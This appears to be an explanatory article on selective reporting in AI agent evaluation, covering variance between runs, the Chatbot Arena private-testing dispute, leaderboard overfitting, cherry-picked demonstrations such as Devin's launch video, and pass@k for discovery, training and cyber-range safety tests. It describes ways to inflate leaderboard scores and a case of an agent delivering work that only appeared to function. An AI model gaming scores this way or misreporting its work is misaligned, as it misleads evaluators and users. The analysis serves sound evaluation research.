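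Readers usually cannot tell how many runs or versions came before a published score. Zeng and colleagues surveyed 171 results from nine papers on self-improving agents, in which the new method typically led its strongest competitor by 3.4 points. None of the results included a measure of variation, and only six averaged more than one run of the method. This doesn't show that anyone hid a bad run, but selection could produce a lead larger than 3.4 points. On Terminal-Bench, the standard deviation between repeated tests of the same agent reached 4.5 points. With that much variation, reporting the best of ten tests could produce a lead of about seven points by luck alone.

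### When a single run is enough

One run of each agent is enough when the difference between their scores is large compared with the spread between runs. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, two runs of identical agents will differ by less than about 4.2 points in 95% of cases. A ten-point lead is therefore convincing, and even choosing the best of 20 runs could not plausibly create it. On a benchmark with 50 similar tasks, the 95% threshold is about 13 points, so a ten-point lead could be luck.

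On nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview's highest score at temperature 0 was 21.4%, well below its lowest score of 28.8% at the recommended temperature, so comparing any one run from each setting would have shown the drop. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% and 63.8% at the two settings on the same scaffold, and even ten runs at each were not enough to show a difference.

A single run can also rank some agents reliably but not others. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs run faster, compared eight agents over three rounds. In every round, Hy4-Preview came first, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash second and Hy3 last. Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash, whose averages were less than a point apart, swapped third and fourth place. One round was enough to identify the winner but not to measure its score precisely, since Hy4-Preview's best round was 4.3 points above its average.

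Differences in test conditions can also bias a comparison. Anthropic advises skepticism about leads of less than three points unless the developers have documented and matched their computing resources. More runs would not remove this bias, because an agent with more memory would have the same advantage in every run.

To detect smaller differences, testers need to average several runs, and they can use a power analysis to work out how many. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* specifies three attempts at every task. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points for a single run, it is about 0.9 points for the average of three.

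## What do repeated submissions do to a leaderboard?

A leaderboard ranks systems by their scores on the same test. A developer who can submit repeatedly can move up without building a better system, either by publishing the luckiest of several scores or by using earlier scores to learn what raises the score. Luck alone usually adds little when each measurement is precise. Learning from earlier scores can add much more if the test never changes and the leaderboard returns detailed results for every submission.

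The best-known dispute over repeated submissions is about Chatbot Arena, which ranks chat models rather than agents, but agent leaderboards can suffer from the same kind of selection.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and the gap between two models' scores predicts how often voters will prefer one to the other. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

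In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused the site of letting a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Between January and March 2025, they collected 5,864 of the site's paired comparisons and asked the unnamed models who had trained them. They attributed 27 models to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that read images.

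Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies and had its own models on the site. They used two of Cohere's models to measure how much a second submission could help. Two identical copies of a small model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

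LMArena, which operates the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, at ±27 points for the higher score and about ±20 for the lower, which it gave as 1054. It estimated the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that new votes after release would remove that gain. It also denied favoring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for.

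The operators said their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply, they promised to state explicitly that developers could test several versions, which suggests the earlier policy had not made this clear.

The identical copies' scores were statistically compatible. If the margins are 95% intervals, two copies of one model would differ by at least 17 points about a third of the time. But a developer can exploit this variation by testing the same model twice and publishing the higher score. With margins that wide, this would raise the published score by about seven points on average.

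### A better version or a luckier score?

A developer's top-scoring version may be a better model for users, or it may have happened to meet easier opponents or more generous voters, in which case choosing it raises the score without helping users. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that Singh and colleagues' simulation mixed these two cases, and adds that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

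The simulation drew each version's score from a normal distribution with an average of 1200 and kept the highest. The result therefore depended on the spread the researchers chose, as the operators complained. The original paper reported a gain of about 100 points from ten versions. In the May 2025 revision, an appendix gives about 50 points from 20 versions, although parts of the main text still give the old figure. Testing more versions should increase the gain if the spread stays the same, but the old figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between versions and the new one implies about 27.

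The appendix also covers the case where all versions are identical, so the whole gain is luck. With 3,000 votes each, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. The appendix gives a gain of 17.7 points for 50 identical versions, but its approximation is too high for so few versions. The exact expected maximum is about 14 points above average, fairly close to the operators' estimate of 11.

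The appendix counts the whole gain as bias even when the versions differ in quality. The table separates real improvement from luck, assuming 50 versions with 3,000 votes each and normally distributed differences in quality.

| Standard deviation of true scores | Expected gain in published score | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points (identical versions) | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 5 points | 18 | 7 | 11 |
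| 20 points | 47 | 43 | 4 |

Private testing can raise a score by 50 points, but most of that gain would reflect real differences between the versions tested. Luck accounts for the largest share of the gain when the versions are nearly the same, and the total gain is then small. A 14-point lead corresponds to winning 52% of comparisons instead of 50%, but it can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

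The gain from luck also depends on the number of votes. With 1,000 votes per version instead of 3,000, the gain from 50 identical versions would be about 25 points. The operators' estimate of 11 points therefore does not apply to tests that stop early.

The 38-point gap between Cohere's two larger models was probably not all luck. If their scores were as uncertain as those of the identical copies, luck alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 40. But one pair is too little evidence to tell how much the versions tested by other companies differed.

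Even a real gain on Chatbot Arena may not help a particular user, because the site measures what its voters prefer. The gain is also lost if the developer releases a different version from the one listed. In April 2025 the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its listed version of Llama 4 was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the openly downloadable version as a separate entry.

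Unequal numbers of tests can also distort comparisons between companies. Singh and colleagues simulated a company whose models were slightly worse on average than its rival's but which ranked first because it tested many versions while the rival submitted one. If the company releases its winning version, customers may get the better of the two published models. But the ranking would not show that the company generally builds better models, and the rival might have had an even better version that it never tested.

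### How many chances do 27 versions give?

On a benchmark with fixed questions, 27 related models give a developer fewer chances of a lucky high score than 27 unrelated ones. Models trained from the same base tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so their scores rise and fall together. Yang and Chen (2026) calculated in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that 27 related models are equivalent to 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how closely their scores move together.

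Repeated submissions increase the lead a model needs before its ranking can be trusted. For a single submission, a lead of about 1.6 standard errors meets the usual 5% threshold. If the developer chose the best of 27 related versions, the lead must be between 2.3 and 2.8 standard errors. Related versions require a smaller lead than unrelated ones, but this reduction is much smaller on Chatbot Arena, where each version faces different requests and voters, so even identical copies can receive different scores.

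Yang and Chen also examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models on fixed tests. Of 394 pairs of neighboring entries from different developers, 391 had a lead too small to be convincing even if the developer had tested only one version, so hidden testing could change the verdict only for the other three. The first-placed model led by 2.6 standard errors. That lead would remain convincing if its developer had chosen among 13 versions but not among 27, under the two main assumptions they considered about how alike the versions were.

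### What Arena allows now

The site, now called Arena, still allows private testing of several versions. By the time it had collected three million votes, it had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models and ranked more than 400 public ones, according to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*.

Arena's current rules are in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. An unreleased model appears under an anonymous label until it has at least 1,000 votes and a stable score, or until the developer withdraws it. Arena then gives the results to the developer privately and removes the model from the site. Only the site's capacity limits how many versions a developer can test.

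The rules are stricter for public models. A developer cannot stop a test once it begins, and Arena publishes the score when the test is complete. To have a score published shortly before a model's release, a developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, release the model within two weeks, and keep it available for at least 30 days.

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to a fixed number of private versions, such as three at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since September 2025 Arena instead labels a model tested privately before release "preliminary" until it has enough new votes, to warn readers that its score may change.

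Arena doesn't specify how many new votes are enough. In its 2025 reply, it proposed 2,000, but only for models chosen from more than ten tested in parallel. Suppose a model's score is 14 points too high because of luck in its first 3,000 votes. If Arena pools those votes with 2,000 new ones, the score will still be about eight points too high. If it counts only the new votes, the bias disappears at once, but the score will be less precise until more votes arrive.

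Arena can discard old votes. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward. Doing the same for every privately tested model would remove the boost a version gets from being selected partly on lucky votes, and developers could still test several versions to find the best one.

### Learning from the scoreboard

So far, the developer has only chosen among versions that already existed. A developer can also use each result to design the next submission.

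Arena shares conversations from private tests with developers, so the tests give them data as well as a score. When Cohere ran three private versions instead of one, its share of the site's requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, increased from 23.5% to 49.9%.

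The operators objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed requests and uses a language model as its judge, so the result does not show how much the model would gain with human voters. The experiment does show that leaderboard data can help a model on similar requests. People who make those requests may benefit, but the gains are a poor guide to performance on other work.

If the test set is fixed, repeated submissions can even raise the score of someone who knows none of the answers. Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions and this person submits many sets of random guesses. A set that scores above 50% is slightly better than chance on these particular questions, and a set that scores below 50% becomes slightly better than chance if every answer is reversed. The guesser can then combine these small advantages by taking a majority vote of the adjusted sets on each question.

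| Random submissions | Expected score of the best one | Expected score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 54.4% | 57.1% |
| 100 | 55.6% | 63.9% |
| 400 | 56.6% | 76.2% |

The guesser would still score 50% on new questions. The gain comes entirely from the scoreboard. Each total gives a little information about the hidden answers, and the vote combines that information.

The same contrast appears in the general theory. If a developer fixes k submissions before seeing any scores, the largest error on a test with n questions is on the order of √(log k / n). If each submission can depend on earlier scores, the error can be on the order of √(k / n). Going from 100 submissions to 400 raises the first expression by about 14% but doubles the second. The second is a worst case, and a developer honestly trying to improve a system will usually learn much less about the answers.

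If a leaderboard reports which tasks passed, a developer could submit several runs, save their outputs, and then submit a successful output for each task that had one. This would work even for software repair, where a failed attempt can't be corrected by reversing it as a wrong yes-or-no answer can. With five runs of DeepSWE-preview on SWE-bench Verified, it would raise the score from about 34% to about 53%, the model's pass@5. The result would look like a single run, even though the developer had used the leaderboard's results to choose the outputs.

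### A scoreboard that reveals less

Competition organizers have long tried to limit this leakage by rounding scores or restricting how often people can submit. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a rule with a mathematical guarantee.

The Ladder records a team's best announced score. When the team submits again, the Ladder checks whether the new score beats the old one by more than a fixed step. If so, it announces the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise, it displays the old score again.

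Suppose the guesser's announced score is 50% and the step is three points. Guesses that score 48% and 52% now receive the same reply, so the guesser cannot tell which set to reverse. The guesser learns something new only when a submission clearly beats the announced score, which random guesses rarely do. Blum and Hardt also tested the method on real submissions to a Kaggle competition and found that the leaderboard remained useful.

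The Ladder only has to be accurate about each team's best submission so far. This is easier than estimating the quality of every submission, which earlier theory had shown to be very hard when people adapt their submissions to the scores they get back.

The drawback is that a team may get no credit for a small but real improvement. With a one-point step, a team that improved its agent by 0.8 points would see no change. A team can also get around the rule by opening several accounts, each with its own record. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test questions needed is roughly proportional to the number of accounts and to 1/ε³, where ε is the largest acceptable error. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many questions.

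For an error of at most five points, 1/ε³ is 8,000. The theory leaves out constant factors, so 8,000 is not an exact requirement, but it suggests the guarantee offers little protection on a benchmark with 89 or 500 tasks. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a way to exploit the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small. A small agent benchmark would need hidden or new tasks in addition to the Ladder.

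### What happened on Kaggle

Kaggle, which hosts predictive modeling competitions, provides evidence about ordinary competitors. Its competitions typically have two leaderboards based on different data. Participants see their public scores throughout the contest, but the final ranking depends on private scores revealed only at the end. A team that has learned the peculiarities of the public data should therefore rank lower on the private leaderboard than on the public one.

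*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a case of overfitting to the public leaderboard in a competition on Higgs boson data. One team led that leaderboard after adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. Its public results showed a sharp peak that was missing from its private results, and it finished eighth. Eighth place was still a strong result among nearly 2,000 participants, so overfitting exaggerated the team's success but did not account for most of it.

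Such cases seem to have been exceptions. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and final results in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) found that public and private scores generally moved together over time, though both could vary considerably.

The Kaggle results suggest that people don't normally behave as they do in the theory's worst case. But the competitions differed from today's agent leaderboards in ways that probably limited overfitting. Competitors knew that a private test would decide the result, so they had little to gain from fitting the public one. Many Kaggle test sets also contain far more examples than an agent benchmark has tasks, which makes each score less noisy.

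Automated search may also overfit more than human competitors did, because a program can try many more versions than a person would and will keep whatever raises the score unless someone tells it not to. Hu and Tang's self-rewriting models, for example, scored far higher on the small set of questions used to select them than on new ones.

*MLE-bench* (2024) tests how well agents build predictive models, using tasks from past Kaggle competitions. It awards medals by comparing the agents' results with the private leaderboards, because its developers had found that submissions sometimes overfitted the public ones.

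### Rules for agent leaderboards

The winner's curse can inflate a leaderboard's top score even if every developer submits only once. In a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified with 173 entries, two agents were tied for first place at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated that selection had inflated this score by 0.9 points.

That error is small compared with a score of 79.2% but large compared with the usual lead. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues placed 13 entries in a leading group whose order they could not reliably determine. A buyer could reasonably choose among these agents by cost or speed instead.

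The number of official entries is also a poor guide to how many versions a developer has tried. Developers can run benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified on their own computers, as the KTH researchers did, so a limit on submissions would not stop a company from testing 50 versions privately and entering the best one. To control selection, a leaderboard also needs rules on who runs the final test, how many attempts it includes and whether a developer can withdraw the result.

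Arena's leaderboard for agents, which opened in June 2026, takes its tasks from real users. It scores agents on signs of success or trouble, such as whether users download the files an agent produces, object to its work or have to try again. Developers have no fixed set of answers to learn, though they could still adapt their agents to the signs Arena measures.

Arena's general rules, which make no exception for agents, let developers test several unreleased versions and withdraw them, but not stop the test of a public model. Arena also lists some models at more than one setting. In July 2026, for example, it added Claude Opus 5 to the agent leaderboard at both "high" and "max" settings. Readers can see both entries and allow for the extra chance of a high score, which they cannot do for private versions.

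Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, averages three attempts at every task for its index of coding agents, so developers cannot pick their best run. They can still choose among many versions of an agent before submitting one.

Yang and Chen propose that leaderboards ask developers for the number of versions they considered and a record showing that they fixed the list of versions before seeing any benchmark results. The leaderboard could then publish how many hidden versions each lead could withstand. Developers could still give a false number, so retesting the chosen version on new tasks is more dependable.

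## What does a successful demonstration prove?

A recording of an agent completing a task shows that the agent can do it, as long as the recording is honest and someone has checked the result. Viewers can't tell much about how often the agent succeeds unless they also know how many attempts it made and how this one was chosen.

### The arithmetic of a chosen clip

Suppose two companies sell agents that change airline bookings. One agent succeeds in 3% of its attempts and the other in 95%. Each company films up to 100 takes of the same task and releases one that worked. The chance that the weaker agent fails all 100 takes is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%, so its company has about a 95% chance of getting a clip it can release. The other company is practically certain to get one. Both clips show an agent changing a booking correctly.

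A clip's likelihood ratio measures how well it separates the two agents. It is the chance of getting the clip from the stronger agent divided by the chance of getting it from the weaker one. With up to 100 takes, the ratio is 1/0.952, or 1.05. A viewer who initially thought the clip was equally likely to show either agent should now put the chance that it shows the stronger one at 51%. If the company had announced a single take in advance, the ratio for the same success would be 0.95/0.03, or about 32, and the viewer's estimate would rise to 97%.

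| Takes allowed | Chance of a clip from the 3% agent | Chance of a clip from the 95% agent | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 95.0% | 32 |
| 5 | 14.1% | almost 100% | 7.1 |
| 10 | 26.3% | almost 100% | 3.8 |
| 20 | 45.6% | almost 100% | 2.2 |
| 50 | 78.2% | almost 100% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 95.2% | almost 100% | 1.05 |

Clips like this are also cheap to make. The weaker agent needs 33 takes on average to produce its first success, so a company that pays a dollar per take can expect to spend about $33. If the company also published the failed takes, nobody would mistake its agent for the stronger one, which would almost never fail even three times in a row.

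A single announced take is also limited evidence. The ratio of 32 comes from comparing a very good agent with a very bad one. Against an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, one success favors the 95% agent by 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2 to 1. Ten successes in ten announced takes would favor the 95% agent by 5.6 to 1. Buyers who need to tell a dependable agent from a fairly good one need a test with many attempts, even if every demonstration they watch is live.

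The company can also choose the task. An agent might always complete the same 3% of booking requests and always fail the rest. Once the company has found a request that works, the agent can complete it live and without cuts every time. An announced take guards against this only if an outsider picks the task or the company draws it at random from real customer requests.

### Takes, edits and staging

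Choosing among takes leaves the footage accurate. Editing changes what viewers see of a take, for example by removing a 20-minute wait or the moment when an employee corrected the agent. Staging changes the conditions of the take. A company might use a booking system that never times out, or a customer who supplies every detail in the first message. A clip can be free of one of these problems and still have the others, so viewers who are promised an "unedited" video still don't know how many takes came before it.

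A clip can also mislead if its description doesn't match what the agent did. Critics made this complaint about the launch of Devin, a coding agent that Cognition presented in March 2024 as a fully autonomous software engineer. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) describes a launch video in which Devin appeared to complete a paid job from the freelancing site Upwork without human help.

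The following month, the software developer Carl Brown argued that Devin had not done the job in the advertisement and had spent part of the video fixing errors in its own code. The person who posted the job then released a video supporting Brown, according to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*. Husain and colleagues consider the criticism decisive.

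Brown's complaint does not depend on how many takes Cognition recorded. Even if Devin had done the work in the video on its first try, and would have done the same work every time, it would not have done the job the client advertised. Publishing the number of takes would not have revealed this mismatch. To find it, viewers needed to compare the finished work with the client's request, as a benchmark's grading program does.

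### Devin after the launch

Husain and colleagues at the research lab Answer.AI gave Devin real tasks for a month. Devin began well, copying data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet and building a tool for checking claims about the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn. Encouraged, the team tried more tasks. Of the 20 tasks in total, Devin succeeded at three and failed at 14, and the other three had inconclusive results.

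The two early tasks are among the three successes, so Devin succeeded in only one of the other 18. If the team had stopped after its first two tasks and published a video of each, the videos would have been accurate but would have given a very misleading picture of the product.

Some of the failures would have looked like successes in a recorded demonstration. When the team asked Devin for a simple visual theme for a web page, it delivered a page that appeared to work. The problem was discovered only when a tester tried to change the theme and found that it had no effect and that the page's colors came from the default settings.

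The trial is too small to give a precise success rate, since the 95% confidence interval for three successes in 20 tasks runs from about 3% to 38%. Grading also depended partly on judgment. One of the three successes was a research task whose code contained mistakes but was still useful as a sketch. One of the inconclusive tasks asked for something the hosting service did not support, and Devin spent over a day trying to do it anyway. TweakTown's headline failure rate of 85% counts all three inconclusive results as failures.

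Still, the result is far too low for a dependable agent, and a separate trial also had a low success rate. In *Testing Devin*, an engineer at Liquid AI, writing as tuliren (2024), gave Devin ten tasks on the company's chat application. Devin completed only the simplest task and part of another, at a total cost of $212.

At launch, Cognition reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the software problems in the benchmark SWE-bench, about three times as many as earlier systems. The testers got similar results on different tasks, which may be partly coincidence. Still, buyers could have told better from this figure than from the video that an unattended Devin would usually fail.

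Devin could be useful despite a low success rate. Four months after the first trial, in *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), tuliren compared it to having three to five interns per engineer and had begun paying $500 a month to use it on personal projects. Tuliren also reported that Devin failed when tasks became slightly more complex. A human engineer still had to finish its work, so it was not the autonomous engineer shown in the launch video. These trials took place in late 2024 and early 2025, so they don't show how often Devin succeeds now.

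### Ten proofs, then 372

OpenAI's mathematical results of 2026 show how much more informative a list of successes is when it comes with the number of problems tried. In August, the company published solutions to ten open problems that an early version of its model Astra had solved.

theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, passed on a rumor that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would mean a success rate of 2%. This is hearsay, but nothing in the ten proofs could confirm or refute it, since they would be the same whether the model had tried ten problems or 500.

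The October 6 release was much larger and included the number of problems attempted. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model, or about 9%. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

The rate is lower for complete solutions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems given to the model. Solving 6% of a list of open research problems is impressive, but a mathematician who brought the model a similar problem should have expected it to fail.

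Knowing how many problems were tried also changes the comparison with August. The number of published results rose from ten to 372, about 37 times as many. If the August results came from 500 problems, as rumored, the success rate rose less than fivefold, from 2% to 9%, and the rest of the increase came from trying eight times as many problems. This comparison assumes that the two lists were equally hard. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI had previously announced a rate of 45%, so the rate may depend heavily on which problems the company counts.

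The most famous results may not have come from the usual procedure. One manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the spacing of prime numbers, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never been able to rule them out. OpenAI disclosed that it did not use its standard procedure for this result, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more computing than the other results. Readers who took it as typical of what one prompt can do would overestimate the model.

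### When failures do not weaken a success

The roughly 3,600 failures don't make a correct proof any less correct. A reader can check that each step follows from the earlier ones without knowing how the author found the proof. A clip of an agent changing a flight is different because buyers want to know whether the agent will handle the next booking, and the clip gives them little evidence about that.

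The number of attempts matters again if the check can make mistakes, as when an agent retries until a verifier accepts its answer. Suppose the model had written a plausible but wrong proof for each of the 3,600 problems it failed, and the check had caught 99% of them. About 36 wrong proofs would have been published alongside the correct ones. With only ten problems, the same check would probably have let none through.

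Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof, nearly removes this problem. Four days after the release, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the theorem mathematicians had in mind. This is fairly easy for the zeta function result, because the statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition from Lean's public library.

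Results without a complete Lean proof depend on slower checks. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By October 10 it had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research mathematics.

Selection also affects reported costs. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used as much computing as three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chat service. If the failures took three hours each too, the company used about 32 hours of this computing for every problem on which it had something to publish. The August announcement likewise put the computing needed to find the ten solutions at about $2,000, according to a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased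 Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That is $200 per solution, but if there were 490 failures and each cost as much as a success, the true cost was $10,000 per solution.

A tester can avoid most of these uncertainties by fixing the problems and the number of attempts beforehand. In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge written by outside mathematicians, and shared its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). The company could not pick problems that suited its model, and readers knew how many problems there were before they saw any proofs. The research group Epoch AI also fixes the number of attempts. It runs each model four times on every problem in its collection of unsolved problems, with a limit of a million output tokens per run.

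### What demonstrations are good for

A demonstration can show that something is possible. If nobody has ever seen an agent complete a certain task, one checked success shows that the probability of success is above zero, however many failures went undisclosed. When the goal is a discovery, one success may be enough. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes the best-known mathematical results by AI as an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research, while noting that several questions remain.

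Demonstrations also show what a product is for. Devin worked through the messaging program Slack and had its own browser, code editor and command line. Users could watch it work or answer its questions. A short video conveys this better than a benchmark score and can help buyers decide whether to try the product on their own tasks.

Critics can examine a public recording. Brown could compare Devin's work with the job advertisement because Cognition had published the video. Without a video, a claim that Devin had earned money on Upwork would have been harder to test.

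Many viewers expect a company to show its product at its best, so calling every polished clip deceptive would be unfair. But viewers who know that a company selected its footage still cannot tell whether it chose from two takes or 200. If they assume many takes, they will also dismiss a company whose agent succeeded the first time.

### What a demonstration should disclose

Mathematicians have written rules for a closely related problem. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study, asked the mathematical community how AI companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks companies to publish, for each result, the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also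 asks companies that release many results at once to explain how they chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty their models failed to solve.

OpenAI consulted the group before its October release but followed only some of this advice. It published the number of problems attempted and the average amount of computing used, but it released prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten results.

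The same principles suggest what a company should publish with a clip of an agent:

- The number of takes, how many succeeded, and why it chose this one. Rehearsals count if the company would have released them had they gone well.
- The number of tasks and versions of the agent it tried, and who picked the task.
- Any human help, including instructions written for this particular task, corrections during the take and repairs afterwards. OpenAI disclosed help of this kind in August, when people worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts.
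- Any cuts or changes of speed, along with the full running time. An uncut recording would let viewers check these.
- The cost of the take, and of all the takes together.

The company should also state who checked the result and how, since a full record of takes would not have answered Brown's criticism of the Devin video.

For a flight-change clip, the disclosure could fit in a few lines. A company might say that it filmed 12 takes of one request, drawn at random from last month's requests, at $2 per take. It might add that four takes succeeded, nobody intervened in any of them, and nine minutes of waiting were cut from the clip. Viewers could then estimate the agent's success probability on that request at about a third, with a 95% interval from 10% to 65%. The range is wide, but it excludes success rates of 3% and 95%, which viewers could hardly tell apart from the clip alone.

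## When is one success in many attempts the right thing to count?

One success in many attempts is the right thing to count when the person using the agent can retry easily, can recognize a success, and loses nothing when an attempt fails. Pass@k then measures what that person can achieve, and pass@1 understates it. For example, a mathematician can have an agent attempt a proof many times and keep any version that a proof checker accepts. An airline passenger who uses an agent to change a flight doesn't meet these conditions, because a failed attempt may leave them with the wrong booking.

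These conditions are matters of degree, and the cost of a success combines them. Suppose an attempt costs a, checking it costs v, and each failed attempt does damage worth h. An agent with success probability p needs 1/p attempts on average, and all but one of them fail. The average cost of a success is therefore

(a + v)/p + h(1 − p)/p

If an agent succeeds in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $2, a success costs $100 on average, provided that a program checks the results for free and failures do no damage. If each check takes $30 of an engineer's time, a success costs $1,600. If each failure also does $50 of damage, it costs $4,050. Someone who would pay $1,000 for a success can use this agent only in the first case. With the same costs for attempts, checks and damage, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time would cost about $36 per success.

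### Discovery

A discovery has to happen only once. After an agent has found a proof, nobody needs it to find the same proof again.

Some designs cost much more to check than others. An engineer who wants a lighter bracket can have an agent propose 200 shapes, test them all in a simulator overnight and build only the best. A chemist who has to make each proposed compound in a laboratory pays for every failure and could not afford the search that pass@200 describes. The engineer's simulator is also a verifier, and any flaw in it limits how much retrying can help.

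Software flaws usually meet the conditions because a researcher can test a suspected flaw on a private copy of the program. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges built on real systems. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The meaning of that score depends on how many attempts the model had at each challenge. With one attempt, it would be a pass@1 of 38%. With ten attempts and credit for any success, it would be a pass@10 of 38%, and the pass@1 could be as low as 3.8%.

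An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender wants to find them all. If a program has ten flaws and each run of an agent has a 30% chance of finding each one, a single run has a 97% chance of finding at least one flaw but only a 0.0006% chance of finding all ten. After ten runs, the defender has about a 75% chance of having found all ten. Retrying therefore helps the defender too, but the defender should measure the share of flaws found.

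### Training

An occasional success is also valuable in reinforcement learning, because the model needs at least one successful attempt to learn from. In GRPO, a common training method, the model makes a group of attempts at each task, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

The useful value of k is the number of attempts the developer plans to make at each task. With groups of 16 attempts, a task with a 1% success probability has a 15% chance of producing at least one success, and a task with a 0.1% probability has a 1.6% chance. If training returns to each task ten times and the model does not improve in the meantime, the chances rise to 80% and 15%. Pass@10,000 would count tasks that the model will almost certainly never solve during this training run.

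Failed attempts in a test environment waste only computing time. Wrong answers that the grader accepts do more harm in training than in a search, because training reinforces whatever earned the reward. Customers get the trained model without the thousands of attempts used to train it, so the developer should go back to reporting pass@1 or pass^k after training.

### Misuse

When the task is harmful, the more serious error is a success rate that is too low. An overestimate hurts a buyer, but an underestimate in a safety test can lead a developer to release a dangerous model. Testing less makes a model look safer. If a model completes a harmful task in 5% of attempts, a test of ten attempts would find no success 60% of the time, yet an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once.

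Attackers do not always meet the conditions for pass@k. Failed attempts on a private copy of a program cost them little, but failures on a live network can alert its defenders. If each failed attempt has a probability d of ending the attack, the chance of eventual success is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

This is the formula for the verifier ceiling, with detection in place of wrongly accepted answers. If d is 20%, an attacker with a p of 5% succeeds only 21% of the time, however many attempts the budget allows. The success rate rises to 68% with a p of 30% and to 98% with a p of 90%. A defense that depends on catching failed attempts therefore gives little protection against a reliable attacker, though it works against an unreliable one. A safety test should therefore report how often the model succeeded as well as whether it ever did.

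### The UK institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into without human help. Its earlier results mostly reported whether a model had completed a range at least once. The institute described Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended range, and dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* called OpenAI's model the second to complete one of the institute's attack simulations. The article *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives the counts. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos each solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of Mythos solved it in 6 of 10.

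The institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, represents the network of an invented company that does sensitive research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a way in. To solve it, a model had to compromise the network without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models did so "in every completed run". GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

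| Model and range | Runs solved | 95% interval for the success probability |
|---|---|---|
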